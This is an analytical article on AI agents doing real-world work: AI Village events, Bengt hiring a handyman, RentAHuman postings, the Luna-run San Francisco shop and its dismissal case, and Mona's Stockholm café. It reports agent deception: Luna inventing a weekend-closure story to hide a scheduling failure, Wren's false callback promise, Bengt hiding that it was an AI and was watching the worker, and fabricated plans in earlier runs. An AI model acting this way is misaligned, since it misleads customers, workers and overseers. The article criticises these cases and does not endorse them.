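The agents spent the rest of the week on preparations. GPT-5.5 wrote plans for the schedule, food, printing and volunteers. Opus 4.8 caught an error in the address, 29th Street instead of 26th Street, before it reached the flyers. Fable 5 tested the material by pretending to be Sam, a shy guest with no technical knowledge who wouldn't ask for help. It found outdated times on the schedule, a broken web page and an activity where a guest working alone would get stuck. The agents fixed these problems the same day. They also duplicated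 work. For example, Opus 4.8 and Gemini both produced the same one-page guide for Schiavo's helpers.

Schiavo did the physical work. She bought supplies, had the posters printed at a shop when her own printer broke, and brought in two friends to help with the demonstrations and games. The day before the event she went to The Fold and tested the projector, microphones, internet connection and QR codes, all of which worked.

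Early on the day of the event, the agents learned that Fable 5 couldn't take part because Anthropic had suspended access to the model in response to a US export control directive. The other agents went ahead with the event, using what Fable 5 had built, including a game in which guests wrote prompts for an AI.

Fifteen people came on the Saturday evening. Sign-ups had reached 37 after AI Digest's newsletter went out and more than 70 by the end, so roughly one in five of those who signed up attended.

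The agents could speak through the venue's loudspeakers with a text-to-speech command, but they were bad at timing. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue from Schiavo because it was condensing its memory. The scaffold prompts agents to do this after every 40 actions, and an agent can't do anything else until it has finished. The agents then had to repeat their welcome because they had left out the text-to-speech command. Kimi missed a cue during the welcome and another in the next demonstration, where Schiavo called its name twice and then suggested that the others improvise.

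A guest named Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked what it was. Gemini called it a utility knife, GPT-5.5 said cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 described a blank white rectangle. Toshi also complained that the evening felt like a "generic AI creativity lab". Opus 4.8 replied that the agents had played it safe because they couldn't see the room and were afraid of failing in front of people. It is fair to say that they couldn't see the room, but the claim about fear is a model's account of its own motives, which is hard to check.

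The guests submitted 13 short texts, including a haiku and a plan for a banquet, to a web page that the agents projected on the wall. The cake read "AI Village Feild Day", with "Field" misspelled.

### Better preparation, fewer guests

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to prepare | 24 weekdays, about 48 hours | 5 weekdays, at least 20 hours |
| Venue | A public park, after Binksmith suggested one | A rented room, one of two that Schiavo offered |
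| Host | Schiavo, whom Sonnet found on Twitter the day before | Schiavo, whom AI Digest arranged from the start |
| Known sign-ups | 8 two days before | More than 70 |
| Guests | 23 | 15 |
| Errors in preparation | Imaginary budget and mailing list, broken links, unanswered emails | Wrong street number, out-of-date times, duplicated work |
| Errors on the night | Dead QR code, a story slide that made no sense | Missed cues, a misidentified coat hanger |

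The newer agents prepared their event much better. They caught several of their own mistakes, whereas in 2025 a visitor or Binksmith usually pointed mistakes out. The account of the second event also contains nothing like the mailing list. Some of this improvement must come from the models, but the task was also easier. The venue was paid for, so the agents had no reason to invent a budget, and Schiavo was in the chat to answer questions. A staff account or an analysis of the full transcripts might reveal fabrications missing from the model-written summary.

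The lower attendance is weak evidence of the agents' ability. The Village's fundraisers also declined, from about $2,000 raised in 2025 to $510 in 2026. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to people being less excited to follow along. Visitors could no longer talk to the agents in the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser had lost some of its novelty. Both reasons could apply to the events too. In 2025 somebody flew to San Francisco for what AI Digest called the first event ever organised by AI, a novelty the agents could not offer again.

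There are other possible reasons. The second group of agents had only five days to attract guests and couldn't freely write to strangers. Signing up online is free, so some of the 70 people who signed up were always going to stay away, and nobody seems to have asked them why. Tekofsky warns that this kind of field experiment can't isolate causes, which is certainly true here with only one event a year.

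People did not obviously help less with the second event than with the first, but they helped in different ways. In 2025 they mostly corrected the agents' beliefs and showed them how to use a computer. In 2026 Schiavo provided a venue and a signature and ran errands for several days. A language model could not have done most of this without hiring somebody.

### T-shirts and a park clean-up

A week after the first event, AI Digest told the four agents to compete at selling merchandise. Each opened a shop with Printful, a company that prints T-shirts and other goods to order and ships them to the buyer. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) records that Binksmith read the results from the Printful accounts after almost three weeks and posted them in the chat. Opus won with a profit of $126 from 24 orders. Sonnet made $68 from 8 orders, o3 $39 from 8 and Gemini $22 from 4. Together the agents made a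 profit of $255 on sales of $979.

AI Digest's model-written summary, *Create your own merch store*, is wrong about three of the four shops. It credits Opus with 40 orders and o3 with none, and reports that Gemini never listed a product. The summary appears to repeat what the agents believed. Binksmith told the agents that Opus had probably misread the interface and that o3 and Gemini might not have checked their orders page lately. Most of the T-shirts came in only one size because the agents hadn't realised they had to click on each size they wanted to offer. One customer had bought an extra-small shirt, the only size available, and it didn't fit.

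In February 2026 a larger group of agents had a week to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports 13 sign-ups, ten for Devoe Park in New York and three for Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers, and the volunteers came through social media. Two days before the Devoe Park clean-up, one agent discovered that the group's documents gave the address of a different park three miles away. The agents dropped the San Francisco clean-up after the city's parks department asked for three to four weeks' notice.

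The best-documented clean-up was in Philadelphia, a city the agents had not chosen, where a volunteer who had read about the project cleaned a park and sent them before-and-after photographs. The clean-up at Devoe Park probably also took place, since the agents later published a guide for organisers that AI Digest lists as based on their experience there. But the agents' own project description is weak evidence, and AI Digest's summaries don't record how many people came or how much litter they collected.

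## Agents that hired people for a single job

An agent with money can hire people instead of relying on volunteers like the one who cleaned a park in Philadelphia. Early in 2026 Bengt, the agent that Andon Labs keeps in its own office, was told to get a gym assembled. It had a worker there by the end of the week, and the job went well. In February the website RentAHuman opened to let any agent hire people in the same way, but very few of its postings seem to have led to paid work.

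### Bengt and the gym

Andon Labs developed Bengt from the agent that runs the office vending machines. Petersson said on Latent Space that AI laboratories are slow to approve things like a camera, so Andon Labs added the new features in-house. Bengt got email and spending without limits, a phone number, a camera, open internet access and a terminal where it could write and run programs. Petersson said the staff monitored it quite closely.

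The most detailed account of the search for a worker is Progkids' *How AI controls people (and so can you)*, a coding school's retelling of a blog post by Andon Labs. The company had already bought the equipment and wanted it set up on the office roof, where it installed an extra camera. Bengt first tried TaskRabbit, the odd-job site, and got eight refusals. The staff found nothing suspicious in its messages, so the refusals remain unexplained. Bengt then found a man named Vadim on Yelp, a site that lists and reviews local businesses.

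Bengt phoned Vadim with instructions, watched his progress through the camera, paid him and left him a great review. Andon Labs says Bengt paid ten times the minimum wage. That would be $72.50 an hour by the federal minimum, which is fairly ordinary for a handyman in San Francisco, or about $190 by the city's minimum, which is very generous. Since Bengt had no spending limit, the job is poor evidence that an agent can get work done at a reasonable cost.

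Bengt did not tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching him. Andon Labs regards both omissions as mistakes and says it will make sure Bengt discloses both facts next time. When the staff phoned Vadim afterwards, he said he had already guessed that the earlier caller was a machine, because "he sounded like a bot", and thought it was funny. He said that the booking had been easy and the payment fast, that gig work was already pretty autonomous, and that he had no complaints.

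His guess about the caller doesn't show whether he knew about the camera, which many workers would mind more. He was also talking to a customer who had just paid him well. A job with a missing part, an injury or an argument over the hours would have been a much harder test of Bengt as an employer.

When Andon Labs told Bengt to train a program to recognise the staff's faces, the agent offered to buy Backlund something from Amazon if he would stand in front of the camera for a good picture.

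### Told to make money

Andon Labs once gave Bengt the much vaguer task of making some money. (On Latent Space, Backlund couldn't remember whether the target was $100 or $1,000.) Bengt immediately signed up on TaskRabbit as a worker and as a customer and looked for differences in price. If one person offered $80 to have a shelf put up and another would do it for $60, Bengt could accept the job, hire the second person and keep $20. But the customer can search the same site and find the $60 worker directly, so such gaps are probably rare and small.

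Bengt also started a design studio and tried to sell SVGs, a type of image file, for $100. Petersson said this provided no value. The founders mentioned no sales from either venture.

Andon Labs' website *Bengt* presents the agent as "Head of New Business Opportunities" and lists a computer game finished in under an hour and the evaluation of a possible partnership with a games company. A language model can produce both for very little money, so neither is evidence that anyone wanted to buy something.

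Bengt had succeeded at one task and apparently got nowhere with the other, using much the same tools. People had decided that they wanted a gym and had bought the parts, whereas the other task required Bengt to find something that strangers would pay for. Backlund thought an agent could already run a simple online shop, given some extra software, but that such shops are very likely to fail whoever runs them. He described the businesses that agents could run today as "sloppy", such as acting as a middleman or emailing unsolicited offers to build better websites for people with ugly ones.

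Hannah Fry, a British mathematician and broadcaster from outside Andon Labs, experimented with an agent called Cass, which tried to sell mugs to save itself, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). The magazine presents the experiment as a warning to employers about bad incentives and borrowed identities. Mugs are as unoriginal a product as Bengt's image files, and they are also easy for an agent to design and offer for sale.

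### RentAHuman

Bengt had to find its worker on websites meant for human customers. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets an agent use tool calls to search for people by skill, place and hourly rate, post a job and book someone. The site holds the payment until the job is complete. People can also post jobs through a web page.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. They downloaded all 303 job postings publicly visible on 20 February. Some postings sought hundreds of people, so together they offered 12,049 places, or one for every 45 registered workers. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

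Some of the February postings came from accounts that appeared to be run by agents. One called Clawdia requested delivery of a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, called Claude, offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location recorded in the file. An account named Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, including the positions of the screws and camera holes, and explained, "I need a body." The posting received 31 applications. GroundAssist, an automated system, posted seven jobs in which workers would phone an organisation (a public library in the paper's example) and send the answers to a web address where software could collect them.

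These are advertisements, and Mehta and Deshkumar don't report that anybody carried out the work. Of the 303 postings, 37 had the status "completed", but 35 of those showed no worker hired. The customers may have found someone elsewhere, given up, or received the work without paying for it. The last of these happened to one of the two researchers, who applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid. The number of completed jobs on this site is therefore weak evidence of how many people worked for an agent or got paid for it.

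The researchers' totals for places filled contradict one another, but the highest plausible figure is 295 of the 12,049, about one in 40. Later evidence comes from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), which examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Customers had already cancelled 531, but YeckehZaare doesn't count these as failed jobs because customers can cancel for many reasons, including a change of plan. One rival site had a single listing and another had none, and by August they had four open postings between them.

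### Mostly people hiring people

RentAHuman attracted attention as a place where machines hire humans, but people seem to have started most of the postings.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Mehta and Deshkumar | YeckehZaare |
| Postings counted | 303 | 779, after removing advertisements and other non-jobs |
| Method | How the posting reached the site | The site's label for the customer |
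| Apparently from people | 204 (67%), through the web page | 676 (87%), labelled "human" |
| Apparently from agents or other software | 99 (33%), through a software connection | 72 (9%), labelled or listed as linked to an agent or bot |
| Unclear | None | 31 (4%), labelled "other" |

Neither method reliably distinguishes agents' postings from people's. The type of connection is an unreliable guide because a person can post through software and an agent can operate a web page. The labels are less reliable still, at least for February, when the site labelled 300 of the 303 postings "human", including all 99 that had arrived through software. The May figure for agents could therefore be much too low.

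Mehta and Deshkumar found another sign of automation in an account that posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which is too fast for somebody typing. This is good evidence of a program, but a short script with no language model could do the same. Even where an agent wrote the posting, a person may have told it to. The share of postings that came through software fell from about 39% in the first five days to 24% afterwards, which suggests that some early users were just trying out a novelty.

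In YeckehZaare's sample, 75% of the postings with an agent label were for something in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled "human". That makes sense, since an agent needs physical help more than it needs someone to write a document. But the 72 agent-labelled postings came from only 20 names, and 30 of the 72 were research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for a later study.

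Workers can't rely on the labels either. Vadim could hear that Bengt was a machine, but somebody who reads a posting marked "human" has no such clue, and often doesn't know what the job is for. Eight of the February postings were for creating online accounts in bulk or similar fraud. Four were for posing as somebody else at work, including one that offered a software engineer $60 an hour to attend another person's job interviews. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that agents could carry out a crime by dividing it into small errands that each seem harmless to the worker. So far the clearest cases point to human customers with dishonest purposes, and the researchers could not rule out a person behind any of the apparent agents.

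### Why one job is easier than a business

The jobs on RentAHuman are usually brief, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). Short jobs help an agent because mistakes have less time to build up. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1% chance each day of making a serious mistake that nobody corrects, such as adopting a false belief about a delivery. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 7% over a week and 97% over a year. A better agent would have a lower daily rate, but its risk would still be much higher over a year than over a week. The messages about a short job may also fit in the model's context window, so the agent depends less on its notes.

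The agent also needs less skill. Bengt didn't have to know how to assemble a weight bench, because Vadim did. If Bengt's phone instructions were muddled, Vadim could look at the parts and work out what to do. Claudius, however, had to make a shopkeeper's most important decisions, about prices and stock, and the employee who filled its refrigerator could not correct a bad price.

Failing at a single job also does less damage than failing at running a business. Bengt lost only a little time when eight people on TaskRabbit refused its job. If Vadim had done the work badly, Andon Labs would have lost the money it paid him and perhaps some equipment. In a business, costs such as rent continue while the agent looks for a better idea, and one bad policy can lose money on every sale.

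A single job also has a visible result. A camera on the roof can show whether the equipment is standing, whereas a shopkeeper may need months to learn whether a price or a product was a good choice. Customers on RentAHuman often ask for similar evidence. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of all task listings required a photograph, as did 57% of those with an agent label.

A photograph can still mislead an agent. It won't show whether Vadim tightened the bolts, and in June 2026 three of the Village's models failed to recognise a coat hanger. YeckehZaare points out that providing proof can also burden the worker, since some jobs require people to reveal their identity or location or post from their own accounts.

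An agent can still struggle with a job that has a clear end if it has to arrange many things that depend on one another. The reading in Dolores Park was a single event with a date, yet the agents spent weeks on unsuitable venues and an imaginary mailing list. Bengt needed only one worker, for equipment that was already there, and could use existing services for short jobs between strangers, such as Yelp's listings and reviews.

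An employer who keeps staff for months has to remember its rules and apply them repeatedly to the same people. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the first dismissal by Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

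## The shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna

Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop on Union Street in Cow Hollow, a wealthy district of San Francisco. The shop opened in April 2026, and by mid-August it had made sales but no profit. It let Andon Labs watch an agent manage employees for months, whereas Bengt had dealt with its worker for a single job and Claudius had no staff of its own.

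### A lease, a bank account and a card

Petersson and Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit, according to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), The Star's reprint of a New York Times report. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, according to Stan's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), also had email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. A separate voice agent, Wren, handles phone conversations, and Luna briefs it on what to say.

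Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. But Luna said in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* that it needed approval from a "board" of Andon Labs staff to change opening hours, make large investments or introduce new policies. One board member, Leah Stamm, also approved some of Luna's financial decisions.

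Luna claimed more independence in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote 13 days after the opening. It said it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff schedule that week without anyone's approval, and had gone to the board only when a checkout tool broke. A sceptical reader had asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from people's, but Luna offered these examples instead, so the public evidence of its independence is mostly its own account.

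Luna's employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Fortune reports that Andon Labs promised in its launch post that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, but added "For now." Employing them this way protects the workers from Luna's worst mistakes, but it also makes Andon Labs liable if Luna breaks employment law. Luna may have come close to doing so. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's reporting, says Luna once approved shifts on seven days of the week, for which California may require extra pay.

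### A shop for slow living

Luna chose the concept for the shop, Andon Market, which its home page describes as a boutique for "slow living". The page recommends things that take time, such as reading books and playing board games without screens. In the spring the page listed candles, stationery, honey, olive oil, handmade ceramics and Luna's own series of art prints, along with free coffee. Luna also found painters and contractors, commissioned a mural and designed a smiley-face logo for T-shirts and mugs.

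Some of Luna's sourcing made good business sense. It took work from local artists on consignment, paying them only after a piece sold, so it could fill shelves without using up cash. One artist, Melissa Ayr, filled in forms and negotiated directly with Luna over which pieces to show and on what terms, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*.

Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people, Felix Johnson and Kaia. A third had joined by late April. Johnson earned $24 an hour and the other two, both women, earned $22, without health benefits. Luna told the New York Times that Johnson was paid more because he had more experience. He had worked in retail for a long time, and three people are too few to show whether Luna favours men. An employer with hundreds of staff would need better evidence than the agent's explanation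 to rule out bias.

A woman working at the till told Sources that her phone interview had gone smoothly, but that Luna said it was an AI only towards the end, which she found jarring. The founders said on Latent Space that the employees were fully aware that Luna was an AI. Both accounts can be true, since she knew before she took the job. But an applicant who objected to being interviewed by an AI would have found out too late to avoid it.

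### Too many candles and an invented day off

By late April the shop had an odd mix of stock. The Times reporter found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many shapes and scents. Bloomberg Law also mentioned the excess of candles in its headline, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Some of the shirts and mugs had misprinted logos that looked like plain circles. Luna had also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and then listed them as merchandise.

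Luna told Sherwood News that it kept reordering bottled water without considering whether the shop should sell any. It cancelled the order and offered free tap water only after Stamm asked it to think about this.

Outsiders can easily blame the agent for things it didn't do. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* recounts complaining online about a huge, awkward jug of soap in the toilet, then learning that Andon Labs had sent it as a gift.

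Luna's most serious early failure came in April, when it mixed up the staff schedule so badly that the shop had to close for three days. Backlund explained on Latent Space that Luna had used purpose-built scheduling tools to assign people to weekend shifts. It then lost track of the tools and started to manage the schedule in its own text files, which became a mess. After talking with the employees, it seems to have decided not to open.

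When somebody asked whether the shop was open, Luna replied that it was closing at weekends during the early phase to give the team a break and time to focus on operations. Luna had made this up, and had in fact planned to open. The story was much more believable than Claudius's claim to be wearing a blue blazer, because a customer would have no reason to doubt that a new shop would close at weekends. Andon Labs found out only when Luna checked its scheduling tools. By May the home page listed opening hours for all seven days.

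Luna also misled journalists about itself. Its voice agent, Wren, promised to phone the Sherwood News reporter back, although Luna can't make outgoing calls. Luna later apologised and blamed the way it had briefed Wren. In the same interview, Luna said that if its workers formed a union, they would bargain with Luna as the owner. It had just acknowledged that Andon Labs owned the shop, and a union would have to bargain with the company that employs its members. At the end of the call, the voice added what sounded like a private note that the conversation had gone well.

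Luna did better with a customer who wanted a bargain. Axios reports that Elliot Lee, a San Francisco resident who came to the shop to test Luna, failed to negotiate the price of a $75 hoodie or find out the shop's margins. Claudius would probably have given him a discount in the spring of 2025. Luna's newer model may explain the difference, but Lee also tested it alone during one visit, while the Wall Street Journal's reporters tested Claudius together for three weeks.

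### How Luna came to dismiss an employee

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed one of its three employees, and said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a person. The records show that the dismissal was a much longer process than "fired" suggests. The main sources are TechFeed's summary; The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), reprinted from Inc.; and Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026).

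1. Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. The employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one of them, when nobody else was working, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.
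3. There were other problems. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop with nobody in charge.
4. Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its rules and to think about whether the employee was really the right fit.
5. Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning.
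6. A member of Andon Labs' staff pointed out that Luna had already held several formal conversations with the employee and given a written warning.
7. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.
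8. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought it best for a person to deliver the news in a conversation.

(TechFeed says that the warning in step 5 would have been a spoken one. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls it formal.)

The employee was on time for only six of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. Luna's own policy required a written warning around then, unless the three late arrivals were far apart or the employee had good excuses. Petersson told Inc. that a human manager would have dismissed this person much earlier.

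Luna had stopped consulting the handbook, which Andon Labs described as having "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The text was still stored somewhere, since Luna found it when told to search. The same thing had happened with the scheduling tools. Luna also seems to have forgotten its earlier warnings, since a person had to remind it of them in step 6. A simple program that counted late arrivals and messaged Luna after the third one would probably have prevented both lapses, but a larger store of notes would not have prevented either.

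Forgetting explains only part of Luna's leniency. Luna noticed at least six late arrivals, and Stan writes that it gave progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training over several months. According to TechFeed's account of an earlier Andon Labs report, Luna and the agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm had approved all 26 requests for time off and given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The two reports may cover different periods, which would explain why only one describes warnings. In both, Luna is lenient with its staff, much as Claudius was with customers who asked for discounts.

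Sources disagree about which model Luna was running on when it decided on the dismissal. Stan names Sonnet 4.6, the model Luna started with, while Inc. and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. The founders had said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they would replace the model as better ones came out, so Luna had probably moved to Opus 4.8 by August. If so, the lateness may have begun while Luna was still running on an earlier model.

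### Whether it was Luna's decision

Andon Labs admitted that Luna had needed a nudge, and it was a fairly strong one. Asking Luna to consider whether an employee was "really the right fit" already suggested an answer, and when Luna proposed a warning, a person replied with a reason why a warning was not enough. An agent that is eager to please could take this as a request to recommend dismissal.

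But the reason was true and relevant. A manager who learns that an employee has already had a written warning should reconsider giving another. Andon Labs could have distinguished between the two explanations by giving Luna the same facts with a neutral question, or with a hint that the company would prefer to keep the employee.

In a different test, described by TechFeed, Andon Labs replayed the situation three times with each of seven models. Four of the models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. After someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, which is known for agreeing with its users, would not fire anyone, the company tested that model too, and 20% of runs ended in a dismissal. Andon Labs concluded that the most advanced models would have made the same decision as Luna and that weaker ones would have hesitated more.

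With only three runs per model, a model that recommends dismissal half the time would still recommend it in all three runs about one time in eight. The result for GPT-4o counts a little against the idea that Luna was just following a hint, since the most agreeable model should follow a hint most often. But GPT-4o may have been agreeing with the employee, whose excuses would also be in the record.

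The search for a replacement suggests that the models had not become strict managers. Luna recommended an applicant who had missed the first interview, and it interpreted the applicant's frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. In all 21 replays, three for each of the seven models, the model also recommended hiring this person. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the trouble with the previous employee, they advised checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays.

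Luna then failed to reach any of the applicant's referees, but it still arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Seventeen of the 21 replays also resulted in a recommendation to hire. Andon Labs finally required one successful reference check for the job. Luna couldn't complete one, so the applicant was not hired.

Within a short time, Luna judged one person harshly and another generously, probably because the models mostly reasoned from whatever information was in front of them. People had made Luna collect a long list of faults for the dismissal, while for the hiring it had an application written to impress and did not seem to treat the lack of references as a problem. A fixed condition solved this, as compulsory price checks had for Claudius.

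Petersson told Business Insider, as Stan reports, that a human boss would have acted sooner, so Luna had not been more ruthless than a person. He also told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The case supports his first point well. It offers little evidence for the second apart from the replays. The stronger models were more willing to fire in those, but firing was a reasonable decision in this case.

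One of the remaining workers was not worried about being next. He told Pirate Wires that his former colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with. He described Luna as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had. In April, Johnson had said that Luna checked in often and wrote kindly, so the agent may have become less attentive since then. In August, however, the worker was concerned that Luna was not running the shop profitably.

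### How much the shop would have to sell

The New York Times reported in April, about two weeks after the opening, that the shop had lost $13,000. Sources wrote that Luna had spent about $13,000. The loss would be smaller than the spending if the shop had made any sales or still had unsold stock. Neither report gives a sales figure. Luna wrote on day 13 that revenue was growing, but almost any sales look like growth in a shop that has just opened.

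The shop would have to cover about $15,470 a month in rent and wages before making a profit if two employees each worked 40 hours a week, one at $24 an hour and the other at $22. Their wages would come to $46 × 40 = $1,840 a week, or about $7,970 a month, and the rent is $7,500.

The shop can pay this $15,470 a month only out of its margin, the part of each price left after the cost of the goods. Luna told Sherwood News that it bought tungsten cubes for $162 and sold them for $225, a margin of 28%. Margins on tea and chocolate were 30% to 40%, and Luna was aiming for an average in the mid-30s. At 35%, the shop needs monthly sales of about $44,200 ($15,470 ÷ 0.35). The opening hours on its home page added up to 56 a week, or about 243 a month.

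| Average margin | Monthly sales needed | Sales per opening hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28%, as on the tungsten cube | $55,300 | $228 |
| 35%, close to Luna's target | $44,200 | $182 |
| 40%, the best margin on tea and chocolate | $38,700 | $159 |

The shop charged $28 for a mug with its logo. To break even at the target margin, it would have to sell between six and seven of these mugs every hour it was open, seven days a week. The customer who wrote about his April visit for iter.ca was the only customer in the shop, where two employees were present.

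Luna could cut wages to about $5,580 a month, and the necessary sales to about $37,400, by having one person at an average of $23 an hour cover all 56 hours. But then one late arrival would leave the shop closed, as the 68-minute delay did.

The true target is higher than any of these figures because they leave out payroll taxes, insurance, electricity, the free coffee, spending on unwanted candles, the cost of running the model, and the hours that Andon Labs' staff spent on approvals and repairs. With no sales, rent and wages would use up the $100,000 in about six and a half months.

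The early loss may be weak evidence of how well Luna chose stock. One month's rent and two weeks' wages for two people come to about $11,200. If the $13,000 loss included these, most of it came from costs that any new shop on that street would have had. It could instead include decorating and stock, in which case somebody else paid the rent.

Johnson told Axios that the shop's backers would cover the rent and running costs for three years so that the AI could learn without pressure to make a profit. (Andon Labs is a separate company from Anthropic, although Axios describes it as an arm of Anthropic.) Three years of rent alone comes to $270,000, far more than Luna's budget. Johnson also said that the staff were not pushing sales. Luna had instructions to make a profit, but at least one member of its staff believed that profit was not the point.

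Backlund and Petersson also made selling harder by leaving price tags off the goods. Customers had to ask Luna for prices by picking up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad. Sources reports that the shop has no technical need for this and that Andon Labs wants people to experience an AI checkout. Some visitors came for that experience, but others presumably decided not to buy something because they couldn't see what it cost. An ordinary shopkeeper would have displayed prices, so the lack of profit is partly a result of the experiment's design.

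### A publicity exercise or an experiment

Barmann writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the company behind it, and admits that covering the story gives the company what it wants. The New York Times noted that some might call the shop a stunt. Alex Heath, who writes Sources, went to find out whether it was a stunt or a working shop and decided it was somewhere in between.

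A good deal of evidence supports the critics. The missing price tags hurt the shop as a business but make it a better demonstration. The shop's home page displayed coverage by the New York Times, USA Today and NBC News above the goods. Attention is also valuable to a company looking for customers and staff, and Andon Labs opened its Pion platform to outsiders in September, a month after the news of the dismissal.

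The founders deny that they are trying to build a retail business, and told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they had no plans for a chain of AI-run shops. They expect agents to manage businesses whatever Andon Labs does, and would rather run such a business first and monitor everything that happens in it. Backlund said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that the aim was to see how models behave in situations that will become common. On Latent Space, Petersson described the shop as a way to collect examples of how working for an AI can go wrong, so that developers can fix the problems before many people have AI bosses.

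Luna predicted in April that the shop would turn a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely, though they thought later models might make the shop profitable during its three-year lease. The shop did not turn a profit in the first three months. Its finances are a weak test because the founders already expected a loss and would see a profit as a major success.

The shop can serve both research and publicity, and the founders have been open about wanting both. Petersson told Sources that most people think of AI as chatbots, and that he wanted to point to something in the real world that was "way more than a chatbot". An experiment meant partly to persuade the public needs an audience. The problem is that Andon Labs also chooses which events to publicise and how to describe them. "An AI boss fired an employee" is a much better headline than "an AI recommended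 a dismissal after two reminders", though the company's own report contained the facts behind both.

Andon Labs did more with the staffing trial than a publicity stunt would require. It counted late arrivals, disclosed its prompts, replayed the decisions on other models and reported that Luna had nearly hired another doubtful employee. These findings would be stronger evidence if outsiders could check them against the full logs. The shop is weaker as retail research because there are no published monthly accounts, there is no comparable shop with a human manager, and many customers came to see the AI. Luna acknowledged the effect of this curiosity in its own post, writing that it would bring people in once but only a good shop would bring them back.

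## The café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, the same month as its San Francisco shop, and put an agent called Mona in charge. A café is harder to supply than a gift shop because bread, unlike candles, goes stale in a day or two, and the café can't sell sandwiches without it. By November the café had not made a profit.

Andon Labs rented the premises at Norrbackagatan 48 and gave Mona the lease and a budget of about $21,000. Andon Labs wanted to add "European bureaucracy" to the experiment, according to the launch post, excerpted under the name lukaspetersson in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and instructed the baristas over Slack. It woke every 30 minutes to check email and make decisions, according to Qahwa World's *The café run by AI just ordered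 3,000 pairs of gloves*. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff (Lukas Petersson is the co-founder), told the Associated Press that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

### What Mona arranged

Mona did much of the preparation well. It read the lease and listed tasks in order of urgency, including registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also set up electricity and internet, wrote the menu and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries.

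Mona made two unusual sales in the first weeks. A customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952 in advance for 300 QR codes that people could exchange for a cup, or about $3.17 a cup. Unredeemed codes cost the café nothing. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months, which cost the café almost nothing. Mona was better at recognising a good offer than Claudius, which a year earlier had ignored an offer of $100 for $15 worth of soft drinks.

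### Steps that needed a person's name

The lease, the staff's employment and some dealings with the authorities needed a legal person, so Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the baristas. Many Swedish public services require BankID, an electronic ID that banks issue to individuals. An agent can't get one, so somebody with a BankID has to log in for it.

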